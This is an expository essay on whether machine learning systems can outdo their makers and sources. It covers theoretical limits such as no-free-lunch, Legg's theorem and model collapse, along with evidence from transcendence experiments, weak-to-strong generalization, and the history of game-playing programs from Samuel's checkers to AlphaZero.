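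These results treat all problems and methods as equally likely, on the assumption that nobody knows which are more promising. Engineers instead try variations on what has worked before, and because real problems share structure, a method that works on one often works on many. Following the slope of the error has worked for pictures, text and board games, so people had to find that method only once. Dembski and Marks themselves accept that a method can do better than average on a particular class of problems. Explaining why the world has structure would not show how much a machine can learn from it.

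### Why a strong predictor must be complex

The no free lunch theorems give patternless problems as much weight as orderly ones. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg proved a limit that holds even for orderly problems. He considered endless sequences of zeros and ones that a program could generate. A predictor sees the sequence so far and predicts the next digit. It has learned the sequence if, after some point, it never makes another mistake. Legg allowed the predictor unlimited time, memory and data.

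He showed that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must itself have a complexity of at least about *n*. The proof is short:

1. Take any predictor, and write a program that runs a copy of it.
2. At each step, the program outputs the opposite of what the copy predicts. The predictor is therefore wrong about every digit of this sequence.
3. The program consists of the predictor plus a few extra instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor.
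4. Every predictor thus fails on some sequence about as complex as itself, or less. To master all sequences up to a given complexity, it must be roughly that complex or more.

Training can supply the complexity that Legg's theorem requires, even if the training code is short and the engineers have read none of the text the system trains on. A network that has first trained on a trillion words is a different predictor from the untrained one, and its shortest description can be as long as that of the training code and the data combined. The data must come from somewhere other than the sequence the system fails to predict. Watching that sequence for longer doesn't help, because the proof already allows the system to watch it for ever.

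A program that learns only from its own games has no such outside source, so by Kolmogorov's measure it remains about as simple as its code. But Legg pointed out that his result also holds for measures of complexity that take computing time into account. By such a measure, a short program can produce a complex predictor if it runs long enough, much as the page of rules for checkers led to a table of 39 trillion results.

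The sequence in the proof is also very unusual, because the program that generates it contains a complete copy of the predictor and always outputs the opposite of what the copy predicts. A person would do as badly at rock-paper-scissors against someone who could read their mind. Legg's theorem therefore rules out a small program that can predict everything, but it doesn't set the limit at the designer's level. Legg also showed that a simple predictor can learn some sequences far more complex than itself. For example, one that always predicts that the past will repeat will eventually get any repeating sequence right, even if the repeated part is a million random digits.

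Legg also found that Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what mathematicians can prove about predictors beyond a moderate level of complexity. This limits our ability to analyse powerful systems rather than how powerful they can be, which fits Alexander's conclusion that makers may be unable to prove that a better machine is truthful.

### Whether learning to behave like a person is intractable

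In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claimed to prove that nobody can build a system with human-like or human-level cognition by training it on data in any realistic amount of time. They called the problem intractable, which roughly means that the work needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. Even a computer a million times faster could handle only slightly larger cases of such a problem.

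They imagined an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and of how people behave in them. She has to find a program, no longer than a fixed length, that behaves suitably slightly more often than chance. Let *B* be the set of possible behaviours and *B*ₛ those that are suitable in situation *s*. Her program *A* must satisfy

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε

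where ε is a small margin that may shrink as the problem grows, though not too quickly. If 10 of 1,000 behaviours are suitable, for example, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and her program has to do a little better than that. She only needs to find such a program with some reasonable probability. These conditions are very generous, so the result seems all the more damaging.

The proof works by reduction, showing that anyone who could solve this problem quickly could also quickly solve another, called Perfect-vs-Chance, which experts believe has no quick solution. In Perfect-vs-Chance, each example pairs a string of zeros and ones with a single digit. Either some short program always predicts the digit correctly from the string, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip, and the task is to say which. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast general method, one could give it these examples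 and test the program it produced on new ones. If the program beat chance, that would show the first case held, while repeated failure would point to the second.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, showed that the proof does not match the informal argument. The informal argument takes its examples from human behaviour, but the proof allows any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including sources designed to hide their pattern, such as a cipher with a secret key. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on a cipher. The proof therefore shows only that no fast method learns everything, which researchers had known for decades.

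He supported this by noting that every step of the proof stays the same if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the labels of photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of pictures. The proof would then show that computers cannot learn to label those pictures, though they had been doing so since 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. An argument that would prove these things impossible must either contain a mistake or use "intractable" in a sense that doesn't rule out success in practice.

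A defender could try to repair the proof by showing that human behaviour is as hard to learn as a cipher, since people can encrypt messages with pen and paper. Guerzhoy replied that nobody can predict an encrypted message without the key, and that we would learn nothing interesting about human intelligence from a learner's failure to do so. A repaired proof would need a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, which does not exist. It would also have to show that no learner's built-in preferences suit the task. Guerzhoy claimed only that nobody has proved human behaviour hard to learn, not that it is easy.

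Children are also a difficulty for the original claim, because they learn to behave like people partly from examples, within about twenty years. They are surely born with brains suited to the task, but this means that a learner with the right starting point can succeed. The remaining question is whether engineers can find a good enough starting point.

Even a correct proof would have applied only to learning to behave like a person. A machine can be better than people at chess or mathematics without behaving like them, so the proof would not have limited machine intelligence in general.

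### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

*Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, a book by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, argues that the obstacle is mathematical modelling rather than computing time. Their reply to critics, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), repeats the argument. They reason roughly as follows. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social environment, and people can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes. They conclude that no computer can have general intelligence.

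Much of Landgrebe and Smith's argument depends on the idea of an ergodic process, in which following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average over all players grows by 5% a round. But a win followed by a loss multiplies a player's money by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, players who started with £100 have an average of about £13,000, almost all of it held by a lucky few, while the typical player has about 52p. Landgrebe and Smith add that real complex systems are much harder to analyse, because they lack even the regularity of this gamble.

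The standard guarantees in learning theory assume that a system will receive the same kind of data in use as it did in training. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this is never true of human life, in which situations and intentions keep changing. If they are right, good results in training do not guarantee good results in use.

That is a sound reason to distrust a model in unfamiliar conditions, but the lack of a guarantee doesn't mean it will fail. A doctor who qualified thirty years ago also learned from a past that won't repeat, and nobody can guarantee that her judgement will suit the next epidemic. She manages because enough patterns carry over. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so they accept that she does this with a physical brain. Evolution and experience gave that brain its abilities without an adequate mathematical model of the world.

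Their strongest replies are to arguments that try to prove in advance that AI must be possible. One argument uses the theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs. They answer correctly that the theorem doesn't show that training will find the right network. Another argument relies on the idea that a computer could simulate any physical system, including a brain. They reply that somebody would first need the equations and starting state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles. This is a serious obstacle to copying a particular brain particle by particle, but trained systems don't do that, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov without a model of his brain.

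They could say that chess is a closed game, and that general intelligence requires the whole human system. Their evidence is that even partial damage, such as intoxication, impairs thought. But this shows only that a brain needs its own parts to work. A petrol car stops when its fuel pump fails, but an electric car doesn't need one. They would need to explain why a different system could not produce an ability that people have through one complex system.

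Landgrebe and Smith also criticise the evidence from test scores. They cite OpenAI's finding that 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined in a popular programming test had serious flaws, and that leading models could reproduce some of the published solutions. Scores on such a test may well overstate ability. But a model cannot have memorised its moves in a new game against a strong opponent, or a proof nobody had written before, so the criticism does not apply to the best kinds of evidence.

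### Training on one's own output

A system might try to improve by generating its own training material. Zenil and colleagues derived a simple limit on this. Let *Q* be the probabilities that a model gives to different texts, and train a successor *R* to predict the text that *Q* produces. The successor's average error is

H(*Q*) + D(*Q*‖*R*)

The first term is the unpredictability of the old model's text, which the successor cannot change. The second measures the mismatch between the two models, and is zero when *R* equals *Q* and positive otherwise. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy. Imperfect training may make a successor differ from the original, but nothing in the objective makes that difference an improvement.

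In practice, copying from a limited sample can make a model worse. Suppose each generation sets its output probabilities to the frequencies in *N* samples from the previous generation. If a model's diversity is the chance that two of its outputs differ, each generation loses, on average, a fraction 1/*N* of its diversity. With 100 samples per generation, about 37% of the original diversity remains after 100 generations, since any output missing from one sample never returns. Neural networks are more complicated than this model of pure resampling, but it isolates one cause of the decline that experimenters have called model collapse.

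Adding outside data can prevent this drift, and its share doesn't have to stay large. Leaving sampling error aside, suppose that outside data makes up half of the first update, a third of the second, a quarter of the third and so on. After 99 updates, only a hundredth of the original discrepancy between the model and the outside source remains. If the shares are instead a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, more than half of the discrepancy always remains. The discrepancy shrinks towards zero only if the sum of the shares grows without limit. But if the outside source is human writing, even perfect correction only brings the model to the level of that writing.

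To go further, something has to select better outputs over merely typical ones. Zenil and his co-authors accept that this can happen even when a system generates almost all its own data. In self-play, the rules of the game determine who won. A proof checker rejects an invalid proof however confident the model is, and timing a rewritten program shows whether it runs faster. They describe their conclusion as narrower than a universal impossibility theorem, although their title says that self-improvement is "not near" without "symbolic model synthesis". They use that term for proposing and testing explicit programs, equations or theories, including when a neural network does it. They regard recent systems such as Fable and Astra as no longer purely statistical language models, so by their account the limit on pure imitation does not establish what those systems can do.

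Their argument is stronger where a model's answers can't be checked independently. A model that factors a large number can check its answer by multiplying the factors, but a model that writes a theory of justice and then grades it may only become more consistent with itself. They think open-ended improvement would require the methods of judging to improve too, and the more of those methods a system supplies itself, the harder it is to tell whether it is improving or only agreeing with itself.

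The table sets the assumptions of each result against how developers actually train AI systems.

| Result | What it assumes | Whether real training meets the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Data processing inequality | The system learns about the outside world only through a fixed set of data | Yes for training on a fixed collection of text; no once the system gets new results from games or experiments |
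| Bound on description length | Computing costs nothing | No |
| Epiplexity (Finzi and colleagues) | The learner has limited computing time | Yes, but the structure it learns may not be useful |
| No free lunch theorems | All possible problems are equally likely | No, because real problems share structure |
| Conservation of information (Dembski and Marks) | Nobody has any knowledge that favours some problems or methods over others | No, and the data can supply information that the programmer lacks |
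| Complexity of strong predictors (Legg) | The predictor must learn every sequence up to some level of complexity | No, since useful systems don't need to predict everything; data can also make them more complex |
| Intractability of learning human-like behaviour (van Rooij and colleagues) | The examples may come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently | No, because human behaviour is a particular source, and nobody has shown that it is among the hard ones |
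| Impossibility of modelling minds (Landgrebe and Smith) | Conditions keep changing, and general intelligence requires an adequate model of the human system | Often yes for changing conditions; nobody has established the second assumption |
| Limit on self-imitation (Zenil and colleagues) | The successor learns only to copy its predecessor | Yes for pure copying; no when a game, proof checker or experiment selects the better outputs |

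## How a model trained on human work can outdo the people it learned from

A model that only copies its own output has no way to improve, and one might expect a model that copies people to stop at the human level for the same reason. As an argument, this imitation limit runs as follows:

1. Pretraining rewards a model only for matching what people write.
2. A model that matched it perfectly would be a perfect copy of those people.
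3. A copy can do no better than the people it copies.
4. So a model that learns by imitation can at best equal its human sources.

A model can cover more subjects than any of its sources and still be worse than each of them in their own field, so breadth alone does not show that it has outdone them. To outdo them, it has to do better than its sources at a task they were all attempting, or do one that none of them could.

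### Predicting a text and writing it

The argument assumes that matching people's writing takes no more ability than the writers had. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, denied this in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). One of his examples is a list on the internet that gives a number and then its two prime factors.

The person who made the list could pick the primes 89 and 97, multiply them, and write down 8,633 followed by 89 and 97. A model reads from left to right, so it has to predict 89 from 8,633. If it knows only that the answer is a two-digit prime and spreads its probability evenly over all 21 of them, its error is ln 21, or about 3.0. If it can factor the number, its error is close to zero. Training therefore rewards the model for learning to factor, although the writer only had to multiply. Yudkowsky's point was that training still rewards better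 prediction after the model passes the writer's level of ability, though he did not expect language models to factor really large numbers this way.

Much ordinary text is also harder to predict than to write. Scientists can run an experiment and write down what happened, but a model has to predict the results from the description of the method. An author may spend a week on a speech, while the model has a fixed amount of computation for each word. Anyone can misremember a date, but predicting which date a person will misremember requires knowing that person well.

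Yudkowsky called it "naked mathematical truth" that the models' training task is harder than being a human. Some readers objected that being a human has no fixed difficulty, since people also fall short at most of what they attempt. They added that the difficulty of a target is a poor guide to how close a particular network will get to it. Both objections are fair, but neither refutes the example of the prime factors.

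The larger difficulty is that a model can predict better than people without producing better work. A model that could foresee every blunder of a weak chess player would blunder too if asked to continue his game. Yudkowsky compared such a model to an actress who plays an error-prone person, mistakes included, without being as error-prone herself. In the list of primes, the model's extra ability shows in its output because the correct factors are also the most likely continuation. With most other text, something else has to bring the ability out.

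### What a majority can correct

One way to get better answers out of imperfect people is to let them vote. Suppose three judges each decide 70% of cases correctly and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right when all three are right, or when exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

The panel is right 78.4% of the time, although none of its members is right more than 70% of the time. A panel of eleven such judges is right about 92% of the time.

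The gain depends on the judges making independent mistakes. If all three always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as each judge alone. If a fifth of all cases contain a trap that catches everyone, but the judges' other mistakes are independent, three judges who are each right 70% of the time overall will reach about 76.6% together, and adding more judges can't raise that above 80%. Voting can also lower accuracy. On a type of case that each judge gets right only 40% of the time, a panel of three is right 35% of the time.

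A language model does not hold a vote, but its probabilities reflect how often people gave each answer. Developers usually have the model choose its output at random in proportion to these probabilities, adjusted by a setting called the temperature, τ:

adjusted probability of an answer ∝ (original probability)^(1/τ)

At a temperature of 1, the model chooses each answer with the probability it learned. As the temperature falls towards zero, it chooses its most likely answer more and more often. For example, players in a certain chess position might find the good move 40% of the time and otherwise choose equally among six blunders. A model that has learned these habits perfectly also finds the good move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, but about 73% of the time at 0.5 and practically always at 0.001.

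Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that the imitation limit holds at a temperature of 1 if several experts answer every kind of question equally often and the model learns the mixture of their answers exactly. The model's accuracy is then the average of the experts' accuracies, which cannot exceed that of the best expert. For example, if the experts are right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, the model is right 60% of the time. The proof no longer applies at a low temperature, because the model picks the most popular answer instead of reproducing the mixture.

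### Chess models that learned from weak players

The researchers then looked for this effect in practice. Using about a billion games that people had played on the website Lichess, they trained networks on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. Each network learned only to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without being given the board, the rules or the players' ratings. To rate the networks, the researchers had them play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish. A network lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

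At a temperature of 0.001, the networks with caps of 1000 and 1300 both played at roughly 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 450 points above an opponent scores about 93% of the available points, so the network capped at 1000 was far better than anyone it had learned from. It passed its cap only at low temperatures, as the theory predicted.

Zhang and colleagues also measured where the improvement came from. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on an average move, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the voting explanation, because a weak player may play sensibly until he makes one serious blunder, and different players blunder in different places.

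The network with a cap of 1500 did not exceed it. The researchers suggest that its training games were not varied enough. In positions that came up often, stronger players chose from a narrower range of moves, which leaves fewer individual errors for a vote to cancel. They say a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that the same comparison does not hold between 1500 and 2000. Another possible explanation is that a small network playing without a board could not get much beyond 1500 on games like these, since the two successful networks stopped at about the same level despite their different caps.

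Either way, the experiment refutes the imitation limit as a general claim, since the network only imitated. But the result is modest, because every move the network chose was one that weak players would often have chosen, at least in familiar positions. Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

### Combining specialists

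Their proof also assumed that all the experts answer every kind of question equally often, which is untrue of most human writing. Lawyers, for example, write more about law than cryptographers do. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90% of the time and about codes 50% of the time, and a cryptographer the reverse. On an even mix of questions, each is right 70% of the time. If each writes 90% of the text on their own subject, a model that reproduces the mixture will be right 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86% of the time, which beats both experts even at a temperature of 1. The model would be right only 70% of the time if both wrote equally about everything, and 54% if each wrote 90% of the text on the other's subject.

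In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguished three ways a model can surpass its sources: cancelling out their individual errors, relying on whichever source knows the subject, and combining their knowledge to answer questions that none of them could. They tested each by training models on short factual sentences that simulated experts wrote about a fictional world, so the models could not have read the facts anywhere else.

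One experiment tested whether experts' errors cancel out by giving each expert correct beliefs about only 20% of the facts and random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on the writing of 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly, because the experts who knew a fact all gave the same answer, while the others' wrong answers varied.

The experiment on specialisation divided the facts into 5,000 areas and used experts who each knew as little as 1% of the whole. The model came close to a perfect score when there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. A model can learn the right answer even when most people share a misconception, as long as those people write less about the subject in total than the people who know better.

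The hardest test used questions that required two facts when no single expert knew both. For example, a question might ask who is mayor of the town where a woman was born, when one expert knows her birthplace and another knows the town's mayor. The model had learned nearly all the single facts, but it answered only 34% of these combined questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. When the researchers had it write out the intermediate step, it got more than 60% right.

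These were small models and very tidy texts, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a modern chatbot would do. The results do show that a model can know two facts and still fail to combine them, and that working in steps helps. Combining facts matters more for the imitation limit than voting does, because it can produce knowledge that nobody had. If one paper reports that a compound blocks an enzyme and another that a disease depends on the enzyme, someone who reads both may be the first to think of a treatment. But the new idea still rests on facts that people had already found. Abreu and colleagues note that their scheme leaves out what they call skill discovery.

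### Weak teachers and strong students

The networks in the chess experiment learned everything from players weaker than they became. Developers more often work with a model that already knows more than its teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this situation at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

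They trained a small language model on a task with correct answers and had it label new examples. These labels contained mistakes. They then trained a much larger model on them, and for comparison trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do. Their measure was the share of the gap that the student recovered:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

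If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the copy. A student that only reproduced its teacher's answers would also score 60% and so recover none of it.

Across 22 standard language tests, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was a model at the level of GPT-2, which was four years older. With an extra reward for sticking to its own confident judgements, it recovered nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% of the gap when the teacher was only slightly weaker, and almost nothing with the weakest teachers. When predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

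The student can beat its teacher because it has already learned much of what it needs for the task, such as what makes a film review favourable. Labels that are mostly right are enough to show it which task is intended, and it learns that task more easily than it learns the teacher's odd mistakes. Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did. But when the gap between teacher and student was wide, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it began to learn the mistakes too.

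Theoretical work has since reached similar conclusions. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that a student is limited mainly by its teacher's quality and by too much training on the teacher's labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds that a student can outperform its teacher even without being larger or using a better method, if it sees a moderate number of the teacher's labels. It loses this advantage if it sees too many, which makes sense because a student with unlimited labels could copy its teacher exactly.

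Other researchers have narrowed the gap by discarding bad labels. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activity whether a label was right. On general-knowledge questions, a student trained on the filtered labels of a teacher that scored 52.6% reached 87.1%, compared with 87.0% when trained on correct labels. On problems from AIME, a demanding American mathematics competition, filtered labels from a teacher that solved under 5% raised a student's score from 18.9% to 26.6%, compared with 27.4% when it was trained on correct answers. The method needs some correctly labelled data from a related test, and it worked less well when the format of the task changed.

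Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that AI agents found a method that recovered 97% of the gap on a set of chat comparisons, where the best earlier method had recovered 23%. The new method also recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding. But when the researchers applied an idea from the project to a full-scale commercial model, they saw no significant gain. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out what the larger model knew.

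In the general-knowledge test, the student scored 79.4% before the weak teacher had taught it anything. The teacher helped it use abilities it had mostly acquired already, largely from human text. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their results too encouraging, because their students had read plenty of human-level work in pretraining, while abilities beyond the human level might be harder to draw out. Weak-to-strong training therefore shows that a student can outperform its teacher, but it does not show where an ability that no human has would come from.

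Pretraining, where the student does not yet know much, is a partial exception. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) finds that learning partly from a smaller model improves a larger one's accuracy on later tasks and its predictions of unfamiliar kinds of text. But on text like its training data, the largest student did worse with every smaller teacher.

### Errors that everybody shares

None of these mechanisms corrects a mistake that all the sources make. A model trained on everything written by 1500 would have learned from writers who nearly all believed that the Sun goes round the Earth. A vote among them would have confirmed this, and so would the specialists, since most astronomers believed it too. Human raters who share a mistake can likewise pass it on to a model when they score its answers.

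Yudkowsky's argument partly solves this problem. The texts of 1500 also recorded where astronomers had seen the planets, and those positions did not depend on anyone's opinion. A model that predicted new observations better than the astronomers' own theory did would have learned something they didn't know. But if someone had asked it whether the Earth goes round the Sun, the most likely continuation would still have been the answer people gave at the time. To get the better answer, its makers would have had to reward it for being right rather than for resembling its sources, which would have meant training it on results instead of examples.

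### Training on a model's own writing

As models write more of the text on the internet, newer models increasingly learn from that text as well as from human writing. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of language models, each on text from the one before. Rare kinds of text disappeared, and nearly all the models began to repeat phrases. Scimex's *Using AI to train AI could cause them to collapse* describes a test that started with a passage about medieval architecture and produced a list of jackrabbits by the ninth generation.

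The cause is much the same as in the resampling example, where an output missing from one sample can never return. Low temperatures speed up the loss, because a model that always gives its most likely answer never writes anything unusual. The low temperatures that let the chess networks beat the players they learned from would therefore make the networks' own games poor training data, because those games would lack the variety that a vote depends on.

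Later work has disputed the extent of this danger. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) distinguishes between replacing the training data in each generation and adding to them. Replacing the data leaves no human writing after the first round. Adding to them keeps the human text, although its share shrinks towards zero, and the paper argues that collapse is then not inevitable. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that adding data can prevent collapse for sufficiently well-behaved models, but that some other models still collapse.

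Researchers disagree partly because they define model collapse differently. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists eight widely differing definitions from the literature. By the strictest, a model has collapsed if artificial data make it even slightly worse than human data alone would have. By others, it must lose rare cases or degrade rapidly. This helps explain why *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of artificial data may cause collapse, while other researchers regard the problem as manageable. Shumailov himself thought that users of large companies' models were unlikely to notice collapse, because the companies check their data closely, as Dhar reported in *Here's why turning to AI to train future AIs may be a bad idea*. He expected more trouble for people who build models on a smaller scale.

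Model collapse is thus a reason to expect failure when models are repeatedly trained on the unfiltered output of earlier models, but it is not evidence that models cannot exceed human level. In the weak-to-strong experiments, the student also trained on a model's output, yet it improved because the questions came from an outside source and its own knowledge helped counter the teacher's mistakes.

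### Models as cultural technologies

Some researchers think it is a mistake to compare a language model with a person at all. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters went into its training. Cosma Shalizi, one of the paper's four authors, wrote on his website that such models "are not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval" (Shalizi, 2025).

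On this view, large models are not intelligent agents, and more data and computing power will not turn them into agents. The argument is that people act on a changing world, revise their beliefs as evidence comes in and set themselves new goals, while a large model summarises and rearranges what people have produced. The model also depends on people, because "without innovation, there would be no point to imitation".

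The account given by Farrell and colleagues allows that a model can outdo the people it learned from. They say that prices and election results go beyond what any individual knows, and they expect large models to help find patterns "invisible to any particular human". One can accept that a market prices wheat better than any trader could without regarding the market as a mind. They also see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not have the abilities of an intelligent agent, since human brains have them.

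Their view does predict that a model trained for good average performance will sacrifice accuracy on rare cases to do better on common ones. Henry Farrell and Shalizi repeat this point in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), and add that such models may do badly on anything genuinely new without giving any sign of it. This is reasonable to expect of a model that has only learned to predict human text, and the poor results on combined facts are consistent with it. The argument is weaker for a model that also learns from won games or checked proofs, because those results don't summarise anything people wrote.

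## How programs that learn from wins and losses came to outplay their makers

The result of a board game doesn't depend on anything people wrote, and a program's makers can play against it to see who wins. In a 1950 article excerpted as *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning*, the mathematician Claude Shannon wrote that a chess machine might well defeat the designer of its program. He thought its main weakness was that it would not learn from its mistakes. Later programs did learn from their mistakes, and over the decades their makers gave them less and less knowledge of the game.

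### Samuel's checkers program

Samuel's program of the 1950s looked a few moves ahead, scored the positions it reached, and chose the move with the best score that its opponent could not prevent. The score was a weighted sum of features:

score = piece advantage + *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*₁₆*f*₁₆

Each *f* measured a feature of the position, such as how freely the pieces could move. Samuel listed 38. The program used 16 at a time, replaced those that seemed useless, and set the weights itself.

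The program learned by comparing an earlier score with a later one. Suppose it scored a position at 2, and one move later its search put the score at 6. The first score was probably too low, because the second came from looking further into the game. The program would then give more weight to the features that had counted in its favour and less to those that had counted against it.

Samuel noticed that, with this method, a program could make all its judgements agree by scoring every position the same, for instance by counting the squares on the board. He prevented this by fixing the value of a piece advantage himself. If he had reversed the sign of that value, the program would have learned to become better at losing its pieces.

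For practice, the program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost too often, the program made a drastic change to Alpha's weights, in case small corrections could no longer improve them.

In the first seven games of one test, the program's play was "extremely poor". After 28 games, people described it as a better-than-average player, though it still hadn't learned to win with two kings against one in a double corner. Samuel reported that a program could learn to beat its author in 8 or 10 hours of play, while Wiener put it at 10 to 20.

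Beating Samuel was a modest achievement for his checkers program. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, published in 1967, he described the programmer as "not a very good checker player". He reported that the world champion, Walter Hellman, won all four games he played against the program by mail in 1965, and drew one hurried game in person.

The program's best-known victory was also less impressive than it seemed. In 1962 it beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM called one of the country's foremost players. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reproduces a later analysis by Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the project that solved checkers. Schaeffer found that Nealey had never won a major event, and that he turned a drawn position into a losing one with an elementary blunder, then missed a blunder by the program. Nealey won the rematch with one win and five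 draws. Schaeffer also records that the program lost all eight of its games against Hellman and his challenger in 1966.

Samuel wrote that learning soon reached a plateau because the list of features was inadequate. He had consulted some of the best players in the world, but they were mostly unable to put their knowledge into words. The program could find better weights than Samuel could, but it could not identify features missing from his list. It therefore disproved the claim that no program can outplay its author, although his list still limited how well it could play.

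### TD-Gammon

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) described a program that partly removed this limit. TD-Gammon was a neural network that started with random weights and learned backgammon by playing against itself. Like Samuel's program, it adjusted each estimate towards the next one. If it estimated a 60% chance of winning and, a move later, only 50%, it lowered the first estimate. At the end of the game, it adjusted its last estimate towards the actual result.

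In the first experiments, the network received only the number of pieces at each point on the board. Its early games could last thousands of moves, but within a few thousand games it had learned elementary tactics. After 200,000 games, it played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games and used features that he had designed. When he gave the self-taught network those features too, it greatly surpassed Neurogammon, so with the same features, learning from results had worked much better than copying experts.

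TD-Gammon was nearly as good as the best human players. One version lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point over 40 games. Kit Woolsey, one of the ten best players in the world, thought its judgement was far better than his own, but found it weaker in technical positions where a person could calculate the right move. Chess programs had usually shown the opposite pattern, relying on calculation to make up for poor judgement.

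TD-Gammon also changed how backgammon experts played. For thirty years, nearly all of them had played certain opening rolls with a risky move called slotting. TD-Gammon instead split its two rearmost pieces, a move Tesauro had not taught it. Tesauro's evidence that splitting was better came partly from having the program play out each choice thousands of times, which could have repeated the program's own mistakes. But several top players tried splitting in tournaments and did well, and by 1995 almost nobody slotted on those rolls.

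Tesauro thought dice helped TD-Gammon by forcing it into varied positions. In a game without dice, a program that plays only against itself might explore a narrow range of positions and develop a terrible strategy that works well against its own play. Researchers had already seen such problems in checkers and Go.

### How AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history. It had first trained on human games, but its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, used none. Later that year, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which applied almost the same method to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero came close to the machine Ashby had imagined in 1952, which would outplay its designer by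 keeping what wins.

AlphaZero learned by repeating a cycle:

1. The network looks at a position and produces two things: a probability for each possible move, **p**, and an estimate of the result, *v*, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win.
2. A search uses these to explore possible continuations. It favours moves that the network thinks likely or that have led to good positions, but also tries moves it has rarely explored. During training it ran 800 simulations for each move.
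3. The share of simulations that went to each move gives a new set of probabilities, **π**. The program chooses its move from these, with some randomness so that its games vary.
4. When the game ends, the rules determine the result, *z*: −1, 0 or +1.
5. Training adjusts the network so that **p** moves closer to **π**, and *v* closer to *z*. The improved network then plays the next games.

The quantity that training reduces is

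*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term measures the error in predicting the result, and the second measures the mismatch between the network's proposal and the search's choice. The last term discourages very large weights. In it, θ stands for all the weights and *c* is a small constant.

Suppose that the network gives a quiet move a probability of 95% and a sacrifice 5%. The search finds that the sacrifice wins a rook a few moves later and spends 600 of its 800 simulations on it, so the new probabilities are 25% and 75%. The second term is then about 2.26, and it would fall to 0.56 if the network's probabilities matched the search's exactly. After training on many positions like this one, the network gives such sacrifices a high probability before any search, so the next search can start from better probabilities and find something further ahead.

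The network is therefore imitating a better player, which is the same network with time to look ahead. By the time it catches up, the search that uses it has improved too. The game results expose its mistakes, because a network that wrongly rated its positions as winning would keep losing from them. Search and game results together let the method avoid the limit on systems that merely copy their own output.

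### Training times and scores

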